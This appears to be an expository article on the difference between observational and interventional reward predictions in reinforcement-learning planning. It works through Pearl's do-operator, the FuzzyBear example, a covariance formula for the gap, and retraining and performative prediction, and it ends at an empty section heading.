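# Observational and interventional conditionals in planning: p(reward | actions) versus p(reward | do(actions))

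## Background: decision processes, recorded behavior and the do-operator

In planning and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards), there are two ways to predict reward from a sequence of actions. The observational conditional, p(reward | actions), is the distribution of reward among recorded cases in which those actions occurred. The interventional conditional, p(reward | do(actions)), is the distribution of reward if someone sets those actions regardless of what would normally prompt them. The two can differ greatly because whoever acted in the records usually had reasons for acting, and those reasons may affect the reward independently of the actions.

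*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) mentions a medical case in which a model could learn that leaving the hospital increases the probability of being healthy. The two are correlated in hospital records because doctors discharge people who have recovered, but discharging patients who are still ill would not cure them.

### Markov decision processes

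The usual setting for the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, presents it as a loop between an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step the agent receives a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. One step later it receives a numerical reward and a new state.

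The function p(s′, r | s, a) describes the dynamics of the environment. It gives the probability that state s′ and reward r follow when the agent takes action a in state s. Summing over rewards gives the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), and averaging the reward gives the expected reward r(s, a). The agent's goal is normally to maximize the expected return rather than just the next reward. In the simplest case, the return is the sum of all rewards until the task ends.

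The chapter's running example is a robot that collects empty soda cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, go home to recharge. Searching on a low battery sometimes drains it completely, and someone then has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The chapter treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If old batteries drained faster than new ones, the robot's state would have to include the battery's age.

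A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. If state s comes up with probability p(s), the expected reward of one step under the policy is

Σₛ p(s) Σₐ π(a | s) r(s, a).

The dynamics specify the consequences of each action in each state, but not how actions are chosen. An agent that already knows the dynamics can plan without knowing how past actions were chosen, but a description of recorded data must include the rule that chose them. This rule, which may be random, is called the behavior policy. It might be a physician's habits or an earlier version of the same program. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) equates the behavior policy with what the causal inference literature calls the natural regime, in which physicians, for example, continue to treat patients as they see fit, regardless of which treatments an observing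 program would select.

Policies also differ in how much they respond to events. An open-loop plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, while a closed-loop policy chooses each action after seeing the latest state. For example, suppose a shop manager can order stock each morning, and the day is profitable if the manager orders when the shelf is empty or holds off when it is full. Bareinboim and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this example. "Order on Monday, Wednesday and Friday" is an open-loop plan, and "look at the shelf and order if it is empty" is a closed-loop policy. If the shelf is equally likely to be empty or full on a given morning, following the schedule is right half the time, whether or not it includes an order that day, while a manager who looks at the shelf is right every time.

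Competent people and programs mostly behave like the second manager. This is sensible, but it makes their records hard to interpret. In that shop's books, for example, every order falls on a morning when the shelf was empty.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph makes this dependence explicit. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one variable to another means the first is a direct cause, or parent, of the second. No chain of arrows may lead from a variable back to itself. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes, since adding an intermediate variable can make a direct cause indirect (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*, 2018). Omitting an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because it rules out a direct influence that an arrow would only allow.

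Consider air pressure (z), the reading on a barometer (x) and whether a storm comes (y). Pressure influences both the reading and the storm, and neither of those influences the other. The joint probability then splits into one factor per variable, given its direct causes:

p(z, x, y) = p(z) · p(x | z) · p(y | z).

For any causal graph without hidden common causes the rule is the same. Writing paᵢ for the values of the parents of variable Vᵢ,

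p(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(vᵢ | paᵢ).

Each factor describes one mechanism: how pressure moves the needle, how pressure brings storms. The causal reading adds the assumption that one can replace a single mechanism and leave the rest working as before. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a paper from 1994 that went online in 2013, builds his account of action on it. To perform do(A = a), delete the factor for A and fix A at a everywhere else. What remains is the truncated factorization:

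p(v₁, …, vₙ | do(A = a)) = ∏ p(vᵢ | paᵢ), taken over every variable except A,

for all combinations of values in which A = a. Combinations with any other value of A get probability zero. On the graph, the operation erases the arrows into A and keeps the arrows out of it, so the action loses its usual causes and retains its effects.

Ordinary conditioning and the do-operator both discard the cases in which A took some other value, then scale up the probabilities of the remaining cases. Ordinary conditioning divides them all by the same number, p(a). The do-operator divides each one by the factor it deletes, p(a | pa_A), wherever that factor is above zero. It therefore gives more weight than ordinary conditioning to cases in which a was unlikely given its causes. If A never depended on its causes, the two divisors are equal and so are the two answers. This is why drug trials assign treatment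 by coin toss, so that the treatment doesn't depend on the patient's circumstances.

The difference also disappears once the values of A's parents are known. Pearl shows that the predictions for everything else are then the same whether A took its value naturally or by intervention.

### Barometers, doctors and confounders

In the barometer example, suppose pressure is low on 20 percent of days. The barometer reads "low" on 90 percent of those days and on 10 percent of the others. Storms occur on 70 percent of low-pressure days and 10 percent of the rest.

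Someone who sees a "low" reading should put the chance of low pressure at 0.18/0.26, or about 69 percent, and so the chance of a storm at about 52 percent. After a "fair" reading the chance of a storm is about 12 percent. Now force the needle. Deleting p(x | z) leaves p(z) · p(y | z), and summing over pressure gives

p(storm | do(reading)) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22,

whichever way the needle points. A person who mistook the first pair of numbers for effects would hold the needle at "fair" and expect the chance of a storm to fall from 22 percent to about 12.

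Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, lists this among the absurd results of putting ordinary conditional probabilities into a calculation of expected utility. Another is that patients would avoid the doctor to reduce the probability of being seriously ill. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, write out the doctor example in symbols: p(illness | visit) is much larger than p(illness | do(visit)), which simply equals p(illness). Illness causes visits, so the deleted factor is p(visit | illness), and the factor for illness stays as it was. (The example sets aside whatever good the doctor does. With that included, staying away would look worse still.)

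In the doctor example, the supposed outcome causes the action. This mostly doesn't happen in planning, because the reward comes after the action and, as Schulte and Poupart note, causes do not come after their effects. But the action and the reward can still share an earlier cause, which is the structure of the barometer example. The doctor example also has this structure if the outcome is next week's health, because today's illness leads people to see a doctor and makes them more likely to be unwell in a week.

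A confounder is a variable that influences both the action and the outcome and is missing from the prediction's inputs. Whether a variable is a confounder therefore depends on what information the predictor has. Schulte and Poupart give an example from hockey. A player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and a shot scores only if the player is healthy and close and the goalie is not healthy. The player and the goalie each have a one-half chance of being healthy. A coach who can see where the player stands, but not whether the player is injured, will find that half of all close shots go in. If the coach orders a shot from close range, however, the chance of a goal is one quarter, because the player may be injured. A healthy player at the same range knows their own health, so it is an input to their prediction rather than a confounder, and the chance of a goal is one half whether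 the shot is observed or ordered.

Confounding can affect deliberate actions as well as passive observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of an experimenter who freely sets a barometer's dial by hand, but looks at the atmospheric pressure first and sets the dial to match. The readings will still predict storms. An intervention in the required sense has to be independent of the pressure, for instance because the experimenter consults a randomizing device. An agent's own history can therefore be observational data, since the agent performed its actions in response to what it saw.

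### Where the notation came from

Pearl's 1994 paper opens with the claim that "actions are not part of standard probability theory". A probability distribution over states of the world determines, by Bayes' rule, how beliefs should change after any possible observation, but not how they should change after an action. Decision theorists had been labeling distributions with the names of actions, with one distribution for action A and another for B, but those two distributions do not determine what happens if someone does both.

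One existing remedy, used in influence diagrams (a graphical tool from decision analysis), was to add a variable for each possible action and condition on it. Pearl objected that the modeler would have to foresee every action. A circuit diagram, for example, does not need a separate node for every component that a technician might replace, because the wiring already determines what a replacement would do.

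His calculus instead has two kinds of conditioning, one for "I observed that X is x" and one for "I set X to x". Pearl (2009) explains the need for both with an example about wet grass in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, the text of a 1996 public lecture. The vertical bar in p(rain | wet) already means "given that we see", so the probability of rain when we wet the grass ourselves needs a new symbol. This probability is just p(rain), because wetting the grass does not affect the weather. Three rules in the 1994 paper state when the graph allows us to drop an observation, drop an action or exchange one for the other. If the rules can remove every "do" from an expression, we can compute it from observational data alone.

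*Causal Models* calls the notation misleading because do(X = x) is written after the conditioning bar like an event, but is not an event in the original probability space. Pearl enlarges the space by giving X an extra parent variable, whose values are "idle" and "do(x)" for each value x of X. Intervening on X is then ordinary conditioning on this extra variable.

The idea behind the do symbol is older than the symbol. In the lecture, Pearl credits the economist Herman Wold, who in 1960 proposed modeling an intervention by "wiping out" an equation. For the truncated formula, the 1994 paper cites a more general theorem that Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines published in 1993.

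### The graph of a two-step decision process

A two-step MDP needs five variables: the first state s₀, the first action a₀, the second state s₁, the second action a₁, and the reward r₂ that follows. (An intermediate reward would add nothing here.) Arrows run from s₀ and a₀ to s₁, because the transition depends on both, and from s₁ and a₁ to r₂. Those arrows belong to the environment. The behavior policy contributes an arrow from each state to the action chosen there, s₀ → a₀ and s₁ → a₁. With one factor per variable, the probability of a recorded run is

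p(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(r₂ | s₁, a₁).

The arrow s₀ → a₀ causes no difficulty for a planner that takes its starting state, s₀, as an input. The arrow s₁ → a₁ can cause difficulty because s₁ affects both the action and the outcome, as air pressure did in the barometer example, and s₁ is not yet available when planning starts. If the planner predicts r₂ from s₀, a₀ and a₁ alone, s₁ is a confounder, and the planner is in the same position as the coach. Intervening on both actions deletes the two π factors and leaves the other three unchanged. If the behavior policy had been an open-loop plan, like the shop's fixed schedule, there would have been no arrow from s₁ to a₁.

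## Deriving the two conditionals in a Markov decision process

Rezende and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step process they call FuzzyBear. An agent in its starting state, s₀, visits a forest (action a₀). There it meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly, each with probability one half, and the bear it meets is the next state, s₁. The agent then hugs the bear or runs away (action a₁). Hugging a teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging a grizzly gives −0.5, and running away from either gives 0.

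Suppose the behavior policy hugs 90 percent of teddies and 10 percent of grizzlies. Over 1,000 visits, the agent meets about 500 of each and hugs 450 teddies and 50 grizzlies. The average reward among those 500 hugs is (450 × 1 − 50 × 0.5)/500 = 0.85. If the agent had hugged every bear it met, the average would have been (500 × 1 − 500 × 0.5)/1,000 = 0.25.

The plan "visit the forest, then hug" has an expected reward of 0.85 under the observational conditional and 0.25 under the interventional conditional. The bears and payoffs are the same in both calculations, which differ only in how they treat the behavior policy.

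### The two derivations

Start with the observational conditional. The planner does not know which bear will appear, so it has to average over both:

p(r₂ | s₀, a₀, a₁) = Σₛ₁ p(s₁ | s₀, a₀, a₁) · p(r₂ | s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁).

By the Markov property, the reward depends only on the latest state and action, so the last factor shortens to p(r₂ | s₁, a₁). The other factor is not the transition probability, because it also conditions on a₁, which the agent chose after seeing the bear. Bayes' rule turns it into quantities we have:

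p(s₁ | s₀, a₀, a₁) = p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) / p(a₁ | s₀, a₀),

where p(a₁ | s₀, a₀) = Σₛ₁ p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) is the overall frequency of the second action after the first. Putting the pieces together gives

p(r₂ | s₀, a₀, a₁) = Σₛ₁ [p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) / p(a₁ | s₀, a₀)] · p(r₂ | s₁, a₁).

The term in square brackets is the transition probability, reweighted by the probability that the behavior policy takes a₁ in each state. For hugging, the teddy's weight is 0.5 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.9 and the grizzly's is 0.1. The expected reward is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85.

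For the interventional conditional, take the probability of a recorded run given s₀ and delete its two π factors. Summing what remains over the bears gives

p(r₂ | s₀, do(a₀), do(a₁)) = Σₛ₁ p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · p(r₂ | s₁, a₁).

The remaining factors already add up to one, so they need no rescaling. Each bear still has probability 0.5, and the expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

The transition factor still contains a₀ because going to the forest causes the meeting with a bear. So do(a₀) has to affect s₁, while do(a₁) comes too late to affect it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) also shows that the calculation needs the causal order as well as the probabilities. In its example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and the records come from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. Given that the expert opened box 1,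 the prize is certain to be there. For someone who opens box 1 without that knowledge, the chance is one half. But if opening a box came first and determined where the prize went, choosing box 1 would put the prize there.

Notation can obscure the difference between the two conditionals. As Ortega and colleagues point out, control theory and reinforcement learning usually treat an action as a label that selects one distribution from a family, rather than as a random variable with its own probability. In that literature, p(reward | actions) may therefore already mean the interventional quantity. But a program that fits rewards to recorded action sequences estimates the observational quantity, even if its designer writes it the same way.

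### How the behavior policy changes the prediction

The interventional formula contains no π, so its answer is a fact about the forest alone. The observational answer is a fact about the forest and the agent together. Here is what several behavior policies do to the prediction for hugging:

| Chance of hugging a teddy | Chance of hugging a grizzly | Teddies among hugged bears | Observational reward | Interventional reward |
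|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | −0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | −0.50 | 0.25 |

Reversing the 90/10 policy, so that the agent mostly hugs grizzlies, lowers the predicted reward for hugging from 0.85 to −0.35. Hugging now looks worse than running, although nothing about the bears has changed. A policy of hugging 9 percent of teddies and 1 percent of grizzlies gives the same prediction as the 90/10 policy, because only the ratio of the two hugging probabilities matters.

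Random exploration moves the observational value toward the interventional one. Rezende and colleagues take the best policy, which hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies, and make it choose an action at random in a fraction ε of cases. The 90/10 policy is the case ε = 0.2. The observational value of hugging is 1 − 0.75ε, so it falls from 1 with no exploration to 0.25 when every choice is random.

### The gap is a covariance

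For expected reward, there is a compact formula for the difference. Let r(s₁, a₁) be the expected reward of the second action in state s₁, and let E and Cov be the mean and covariance when s₁ comes from the transition dynamics, p(s₁ | s₀, a₀). The observational value is then E[π(a₁ | s₁) · r(s₁, a₁)] / E[π(a₁ | s₁)], and the interventional value is simply E[r(s₁, a₁)]. Subtract the second from the first and use a common denominator:

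gap = (E[π · r] − E[π] · E[r]) / E[π] = Cov(π(a₁ | s₁), r(s₁, a₁)) / E[π(a₁ | s₁)].

For the 90/10 policy, the covariance is 0.3 and the average chance of a hug is 0.5, so the gap is 0.6, the difference between 0.85 and 0.25. Reversing the policy changes only the sign of the covariance.

The denominator is positive, so the gap has the same sign as the covariance. Records overstate an action's expected reward if the agent took it mostly in states where it yields high reward, and understate it if the agent took it mostly where it yields low reward.

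Records of competent behavior can understate an action's value. The covariance is computed for one action across states, whereas a competent agent chooses by comparing actions within a state. Suppose half of all days are stormy. Carrying an umbrella gives a reward of −1 in a storm and 1 in sunshine, and going without gives −3 in a storm and 2 in sunshine. The best policy carries the umbrella only in storms, so the average recorded reward on umbrella days is −1. Carrying one every day would average 0. The observational value is too low because the policy uses the umbrella only on stormy days, when rewards are lower with or without it.

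Survey statisticians know the same formula from a different problem. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, uses it for the error that comes from averaging only those members of a population who happen to be in the data, and links it to a 1954 result by Hartley and Ross. Meng then splits the error into three factors:

gap = ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ.

In the forest, the population is all visits, and the recorded members are the visits that ended in a hug. Here f is the share of visits that ended in a hug, σ is the standard deviation across bears of the reward a hug would give, and ρ is the correlation between that reward and whether the agent hugged. The 90/10 policy has ρ = 0.8, f = 0.5 and σ = 0.75, and the product is again 0.6. The policy that hugs 9 percent of teddies and 1 percent of grizzlies has a ρ of only about 0.18, but it hugs on just 5 percent of visits.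 This raises the middle factor from 1 to about 4.4, so the gap is still 0.6.

So a weak correlation can produce a large error when the action is rare. More data from the same policy won't reduce the error, since f is a share and doesn't grow with the number of samples. In Meng's application to a survey of the 2016 US presidential election, a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it made 2.3 million responses about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400.

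*Mitigating Overestimation in Stochastic Environments* (Fyksen, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, gives another example of the effect of rarity. An agent chooses between actions X and Y twice. On the first choice, X gives no reward and leads to a rich state with probability 0.9, while Y gives a reward of 5 and leads to the rich state with probability 0.1. Otherwise, the agent enters a poor state. In the rich state, X gives 10 and Y gives 0. In the poor state, X gives 0 and Y gives 1. The behavior policy takes the better action 95 percent of the time.

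| Plan | Observational value | Interventional value | Covariance | Chance of the second action, given the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, then X | 9.94 | 9 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Y, then X | 11.79 | 6 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

(The thesis prints 2 as the interventional value of the second plan, but its own payoffs and probabilities give 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.)

The covariance is the same for both plans, but the gap for "Y, then X" is about six times as large because the agent rarely follows Y with X. When it does, it is in the rich state about 68 percent of the time, although Y leads there only 10 percent of the time. The observational values therefore rank the two plans in the wrong order.

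### When the two agree

The covariance formula also shows that the gap is zero when the transition is deterministic. If only one state can follow s₀ and a₀, then s₁ does not vary, so it cannot covary with anything. For example, if every bear in the forest is a teddy, a hug gives no new information about the bear.

This agreement can fail badly if the transition is only nearly deterministic. Suppose 99 percent of the bears are grizzlies, the rest are teddies, and the agent hugs only teddies. The interventional value of hugging is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (−0.5) = −0.485, but every recorded hug has a reward of 1 because it comes from the 1 percent of encounters that are with teddies.

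The gap is also zero if the behavior policy ignores s₁. Then π(a₁ | s₁) is the same number in every state and cancels from the top and bottom of the observational formula. This covers coin tosses and fixed schedules, as well as an agent that hugs everything. Fyksen explains both this case and the deterministic one with the causal graph: in each of them, the arrow from state to action no longer carries any information that matters for the prediction. Rezende and colleagues consider state-blind behavior as a practical remedy, but object that in a complex environment it would take an enormous amount of data to reach the interesting states. (Conditioning on s₁ would also close the gap, but the planner doesn't have s₁ yet.)

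Finally, the two conditionals agree if the action's reward does not depend on s₁. For example, running away has a reward of 0 whichever bear is present. The 90/10 agent runs mostly from grizzlies, so a recorded run is strong evidence of a grizzly. A planner that conditions on running can therefore be quite wrong about the bear it faces, but it still predicts the correct reward.

With three or more possible states, the covariance can be zero by coincidence even though both the policy and the reward vary with the state. The expected rewards then agree, but the distributions may still differ. For the distributions to agree, the covariance between π(a₁ | s₁) and p(r₂ | s₁, a₁) must be zero for every possible reward r₂. A deterministic transition or a policy that ignores the state guarantees this, but a reward whose average doesn't depend on s₁ does not, because its spread might still depend on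 s₁.

### Longer plans

Now take a plan of T actions, a₀ to aₖ with k = T − 1, and predict the reward that follows the last one. The interventional conditional multiplies the transition probabilities along each possible path of states s₁, …, sₖ and adds up the paths:

p(rₖ₊₁ | s₀, do(a₀), …, do(aₖ)) = Σ [∏ₜ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)] · p(rₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ),

with t running from 1 to k. The observational conditional has an extra policy factor for every action after the first:

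p(rₖ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, …, aₖ) = (1/Z) · Σ [∏ₜ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) · π(aₜ | sₜ)] · p(rₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ).

Here Z is the same sum without the reward factor, and dividing by it makes the path weights sum to one. The factor π(a₀ | s₀) would appear in both the sum and Z, so it cancels.

Rezende and colleagues compute the observational version one step at a time, keeping a running distribution over the current state. For each action in the plan, they multiply the probability of every state by π(aₜ | sₜ), rescale the results to sum to one, and then apply the transition to get the distribution over the next state. Each additional action that depends on the state therefore adds evidence about which states the agent has been in. The interventional version applies the transitions without the reweighting.

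How much this matters depends on how long the state lasts. Suppose the same bear stays around and the 90/10 agent chooses afresh at each step whether to hug it. Each recorded hug multiplies the odds of a teddy by nine:

| Hugs in a row | Odds of a teddy | Observational reward of the last hug | Interventional reward of the last hug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 0.850 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 0.982 | 0.25 |
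| 3 | 729 to 1 | 0.998 | 0.25 |

If a new bear arrived at every step instead, independently of the last one, earlier hugs would give no information about the current bear. The error would stay at 0.6 per hug and add up over the plan.

Later actions also serve as evidence about earlier rewards. If the planner conditions on two hugs of the same bear, its prediction for the first hug rises from 0.85 to 0.98 as well, even though the second hug comes later and cannot affect the first hug's reward. Anyone who predicts a plan's total return by conditioning on all of its actions makes this error in the earlier rewards too.

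Let W be the product of the policy factors π(a₁ | s₁) to π(aₖ | sₖ) along a path, and let G be the final reward or the total return. With paths drawn from the interventional distribution, the gap is again Cov(W, G)/E[W]. Long plans usually have a very small E[W], because a reactive agent seldom produces any particular long sequence of actions.

*Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) works out how severe this problem can be for programs that learn the value of short action sequences, or "chunks", from recorded data. It compares the states that follow a chunk in the data with those that would follow if the agent executed the same chunk open-loop. It measures the gap by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For hugging in the 90/10 forest, this distance is 0.4, since the probability of a teddy is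 0.9 in one distribution and 0.5 in the other.

Suppose this distance is at most ε on average over the recorded chunks, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now. Li and colleagues prove that the learned value of replaying the recorded chunks of length h can then be wrong by at most

γε / [(1 − γ)(1 − (1 − ε)γʰ)].

With γ = 0.99, chunks of five actions and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 17 on a scale with a maximum of 100. The bound is tight for ε up to one half, because the learned values are too high by exactly this amount in some processes and too low by the same amount in others.

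However, a small average distance does little to protect a program that searches for the best chunk, because a rare chunk can have a huge distance and barely affect the average. Li and colleagues show that the program may then choose a very poor chunk even if the best one is in the data, because it cannot distinguish a rare lucky success from one that a closed-loop policy achieves reliably. They rule this out by requiring the distance to be small for every chunk in the data.

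### What the observational conditional gets right

The observational conditional is a correct description of the records, and it gives the right answer to one question about value. Multiply the observational value of each second action by how often the behavior policy took it. The frequency p(a₁ | s₀, a₀) cancels the denominator that Bayes' rule introduced:

Σₐ₁ p(a₁ | s₀, a₀) · E[r₂ | s₀, a₀, a₁] = Σₛ₁ p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) Σₐ₁ π(a₁ | s₁) · r(s₁, a₁).

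The right-hand side is the expected reward of following the behavior policy after a₀. In the forest, the 90/10 agent hugs half the time and runs half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.425. Over 1,000 visits, the total reward is 450 from teddies and −25 from grizzlies, which also averages 0.425. This is why Rezende and colleagues find that a value learned from s₀ and a₀ alone stays correct, and that a model with only actions as inputs is sound as long as the simulated policy is the one that produced the data.

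Averaging the interventional values with the same frequencies gives 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.125, which is what an agent would earn by tossing a coin to decide whether to hug, without looking at the bear. The 90/10 agent earns 0.3 more by matching its action to the bear, and this gain is the sum of the covariances for hugging and running. The sum is never negative for an optimal policy, because tossing coins cannot do better than the best policy. In the umbrella example, the records understate the value of carrying an umbrella by 1 but overstate the value of going without one by 2.5.

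The problem arises when a planner keeps the observational values but changes the action frequencies. The highest of several values is at least their average, so the planner always expects the best-looking second action to earn at least as much as the behavior policy did. In the forest, that action is hugging. A planner that switches from hugging half the time to hugging every time would expect its reward to double from 0.425 to 0.85, but the reward would fall to 0.25.

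## The case for planning with the interventional conditional

A planner looks for actions that will earn more reward than the recorded ones did. If the agent starts taking them, it has a new policy. The observational conditional contains the old policy as a factor, so adopting the plan invalidates the prediction the plan was based on. The main argument for planning with the interventional conditional is that it contains only the transition and reward dynamics, which don't change when the policy does.

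In the forest, the observational value of hugging falls from 0.85 to 0.25 once the agent hugs every bear, while the interventional value was 0.25 from the start. If a plan fixes its actions in advance, the observational value will equal the interventional value once the agent follows the plan.

Planners can make large changes of policy, and their search favors actions for which the model is too optimistic, so errors can be large even if a small change of policy usually causes only a small one. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this as a long-known problem in reinforcement learning and argue that a model meant for decisions should make interventional predictions.

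### Causally correct models

Any prediction from past data assumes that something will stay the same, so anyone who claims a model is robust has to specify which changes it is robust to. Rezende and colleagues describe these changes as a set of interventions, each of which replaces one or more factors of the process with new ones. They call a model that fits the original data causally correct with respect to that set if it stays accurate after every intervention in it. One can test this by making the same replacement in the model and in the real process, then comparing the results.

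A policy intervention replaces the behavior policy with another policy and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. A model is robust to policy change if it is causally correct for every policy the planner might choose.

The choice of set matters a great deal. Every accurate model is causally correct with respect to the empty set. A model that learned the observational rewards from the 90/10 policy would even survive a switch to hugging 9 percent of teddies and 1 percent of grizzlies, since the ratio is the same. It fails if the agent starts hugging everything. The interventional conditional stays accurate for every fixed sequence of actions, and for sequences that the agent draws by lot. (Valuing a policy that looks at the bear first takes the separate transition and reward factors, not just their sum.)

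### The option of staying home

A wrong prediction does harm only when it changes a decision, and in the original forest example it often doesn't. With the 90/10 records, for example, both conditionals rank hugging above running. Rezende and colleagues therefore add a third option, staying home for a guaranteed reward of 0.6. An agent that enters the forest can earn at most 0.5 on average, by hugging the teddies and running from the grizzlies, so it should stay home.

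Suppose the behavior policy picks the right response to either bear with probability q. The bears are equally common, so a fraction q of the recorded hugs were with teddies, and the observational value of "visit the forest, then hug" is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−0.5) = 1.5q − 0.5.

This is greater than 0.6 whenever q is above 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73.

| Chance of the right response, q | Observational value of visiting and hugging | What the behavior policy earns per visit | Choice of a planner using the observational value |
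|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Home |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.275 | Home |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.3125 | Forest |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.425 | Forest |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Forest |

The planner makes the right choice when its records come from a clumsy agent, but the wrong one when they come from an expert. Random exploration would correct this error, and the planner would stay home, only if the expert chose at random more than 53 percent of the time.

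A planner that uses the interventional conditional compares values of 0.25 for hugging, 0 for running and 0.6 for staying home, so it stays home whatever the behavior policy was. The 0.25 is too low for an agent that can look before it acts, but this doesn't change the choice here because even the best such agent gets less than 0.6.

### Whether fresh data cure the error

The obvious remedy is to let the agent act on the plan, collect new data and refit the model. Whether this works depends on what the agent does when it meets the bear.

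If the agent commits to the plan and hugs blindly, it earns an average of 0.25 per visit. A model fitted to the new data predicts 0.25, so the agent corrects its error and goes back to staying home. The correction takes longer if the designer keeps the 500 old hugs from the 90/10 policy, which averaged 0.85. The combined average then takes 358 blind hugs to fall below 0.6, the average reward for staying home, and each of those hugs earns 0.35 less on average than staying home would.

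Many planners work out a whole sequence of actions but take only the first one, then plan again when they see what happened. Such an agent goes to the forest because "visit, then hug" looks good. Once there, it sees the bear, which is now an input to its prediction, and responds correctly. It earns 0.5 per visit, 0.1 less than it would earn at home. But it hugs only teddies, so every hug in the new data has a reward of 1. The retrained model therefore predicts 1 for "visit, then hug", and the agent goes back to the forest.

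More data of this kind will never correct the error, because the plan the agent evaluated includes hugging grizzlies, and the agent stops following that plan whenever it meets one. In Rezende and colleagues' experiments, an agent that searched with the observational model kept choosing the forest.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) studies the general problem of models whose use changes the data. In one example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if no other model would predict better on the data that results from using it, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A stable model need not be the best one, because another model might predict even better on the data that would result from its own use.

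The looking agent's model is stable in this sense. It makes no prediction errors on its own data, since hugs earn 1 and runs earn 0, as predicted. The harm shows up only in the reward, which prediction error doesn't measure. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes a similar situation in medicine, where using a model to choose treatments can harm a group of patients without reducing the model's predictive power.

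Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, retraining converges to a stable model close to the best one. One condition is that small changes in the model don't change the data too sharply. Planning easily breaks this condition, because the agent switches from never going to the forest to always going when the forest's predicted value moves from just below 0.6 to just above it.

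Retraining may then never converge. Suppose an agent hugs without looking when it follows a plan, but looks at the bear on occasional exploratory visits, and its designer fits each model only to the latest data. After a period at home, the only recent data on hugging come from exploratory visits, so the new model predicts 1 for hugging. The agent returns to the forest and hugs without looking. The next model predicts 0.25, so the agent goes home again. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an abstract example of such a cycle, in which retraining alternates between two models forever because no stable model exists. It notes that sudden jumps in the data are common when people act on whether a prediction passes a threshold.

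Comparing predicted and actual rewards reveals the looking agent's mistake without any causal analysis, since the model predicts 1 per visit and the agent receives 0.5. A separate predictor that used only the first action, "visit the forest", would learn the correct value of 0.5 and keep the agent at home. Rezende and colleagues give this as one reason why MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model, copes better than expected with such environments. MuZero's search includes a value for the first action alone, but averages it with the values of longer sequences, so the first-action value gets less weight as the search grows.

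### Changes in the dynamics

The interventional conditional is robust only to changes in policy. If the share of grizzlies rises from 50 to 80 percent, blind hugging earns an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.2, so the old figure of 0.25 is wrong. Rezende and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their corrected models.

The policy itself might also change the dynamics. If bears grow wary of an agent that hugs them all, they will no longer react as they did in the records. Strictly speaking, the state was incomplete, because it should have included how the bears had been treated. But a planner with an incomplete state has no guarantee that the transition probabilities will stay the same under its new policy.

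A planner that stores the transition and reward factors separately can adapt to changes more easily than one that stores only the number 0.25. Given the new share of grizzlies, it can replace the transition factor and keep the reward factor. To do this, it needs information about which mechanism changed and how that mechanism connects to the others. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) models such changes as interventions on the environment.

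### Richens and Everitt's theorem

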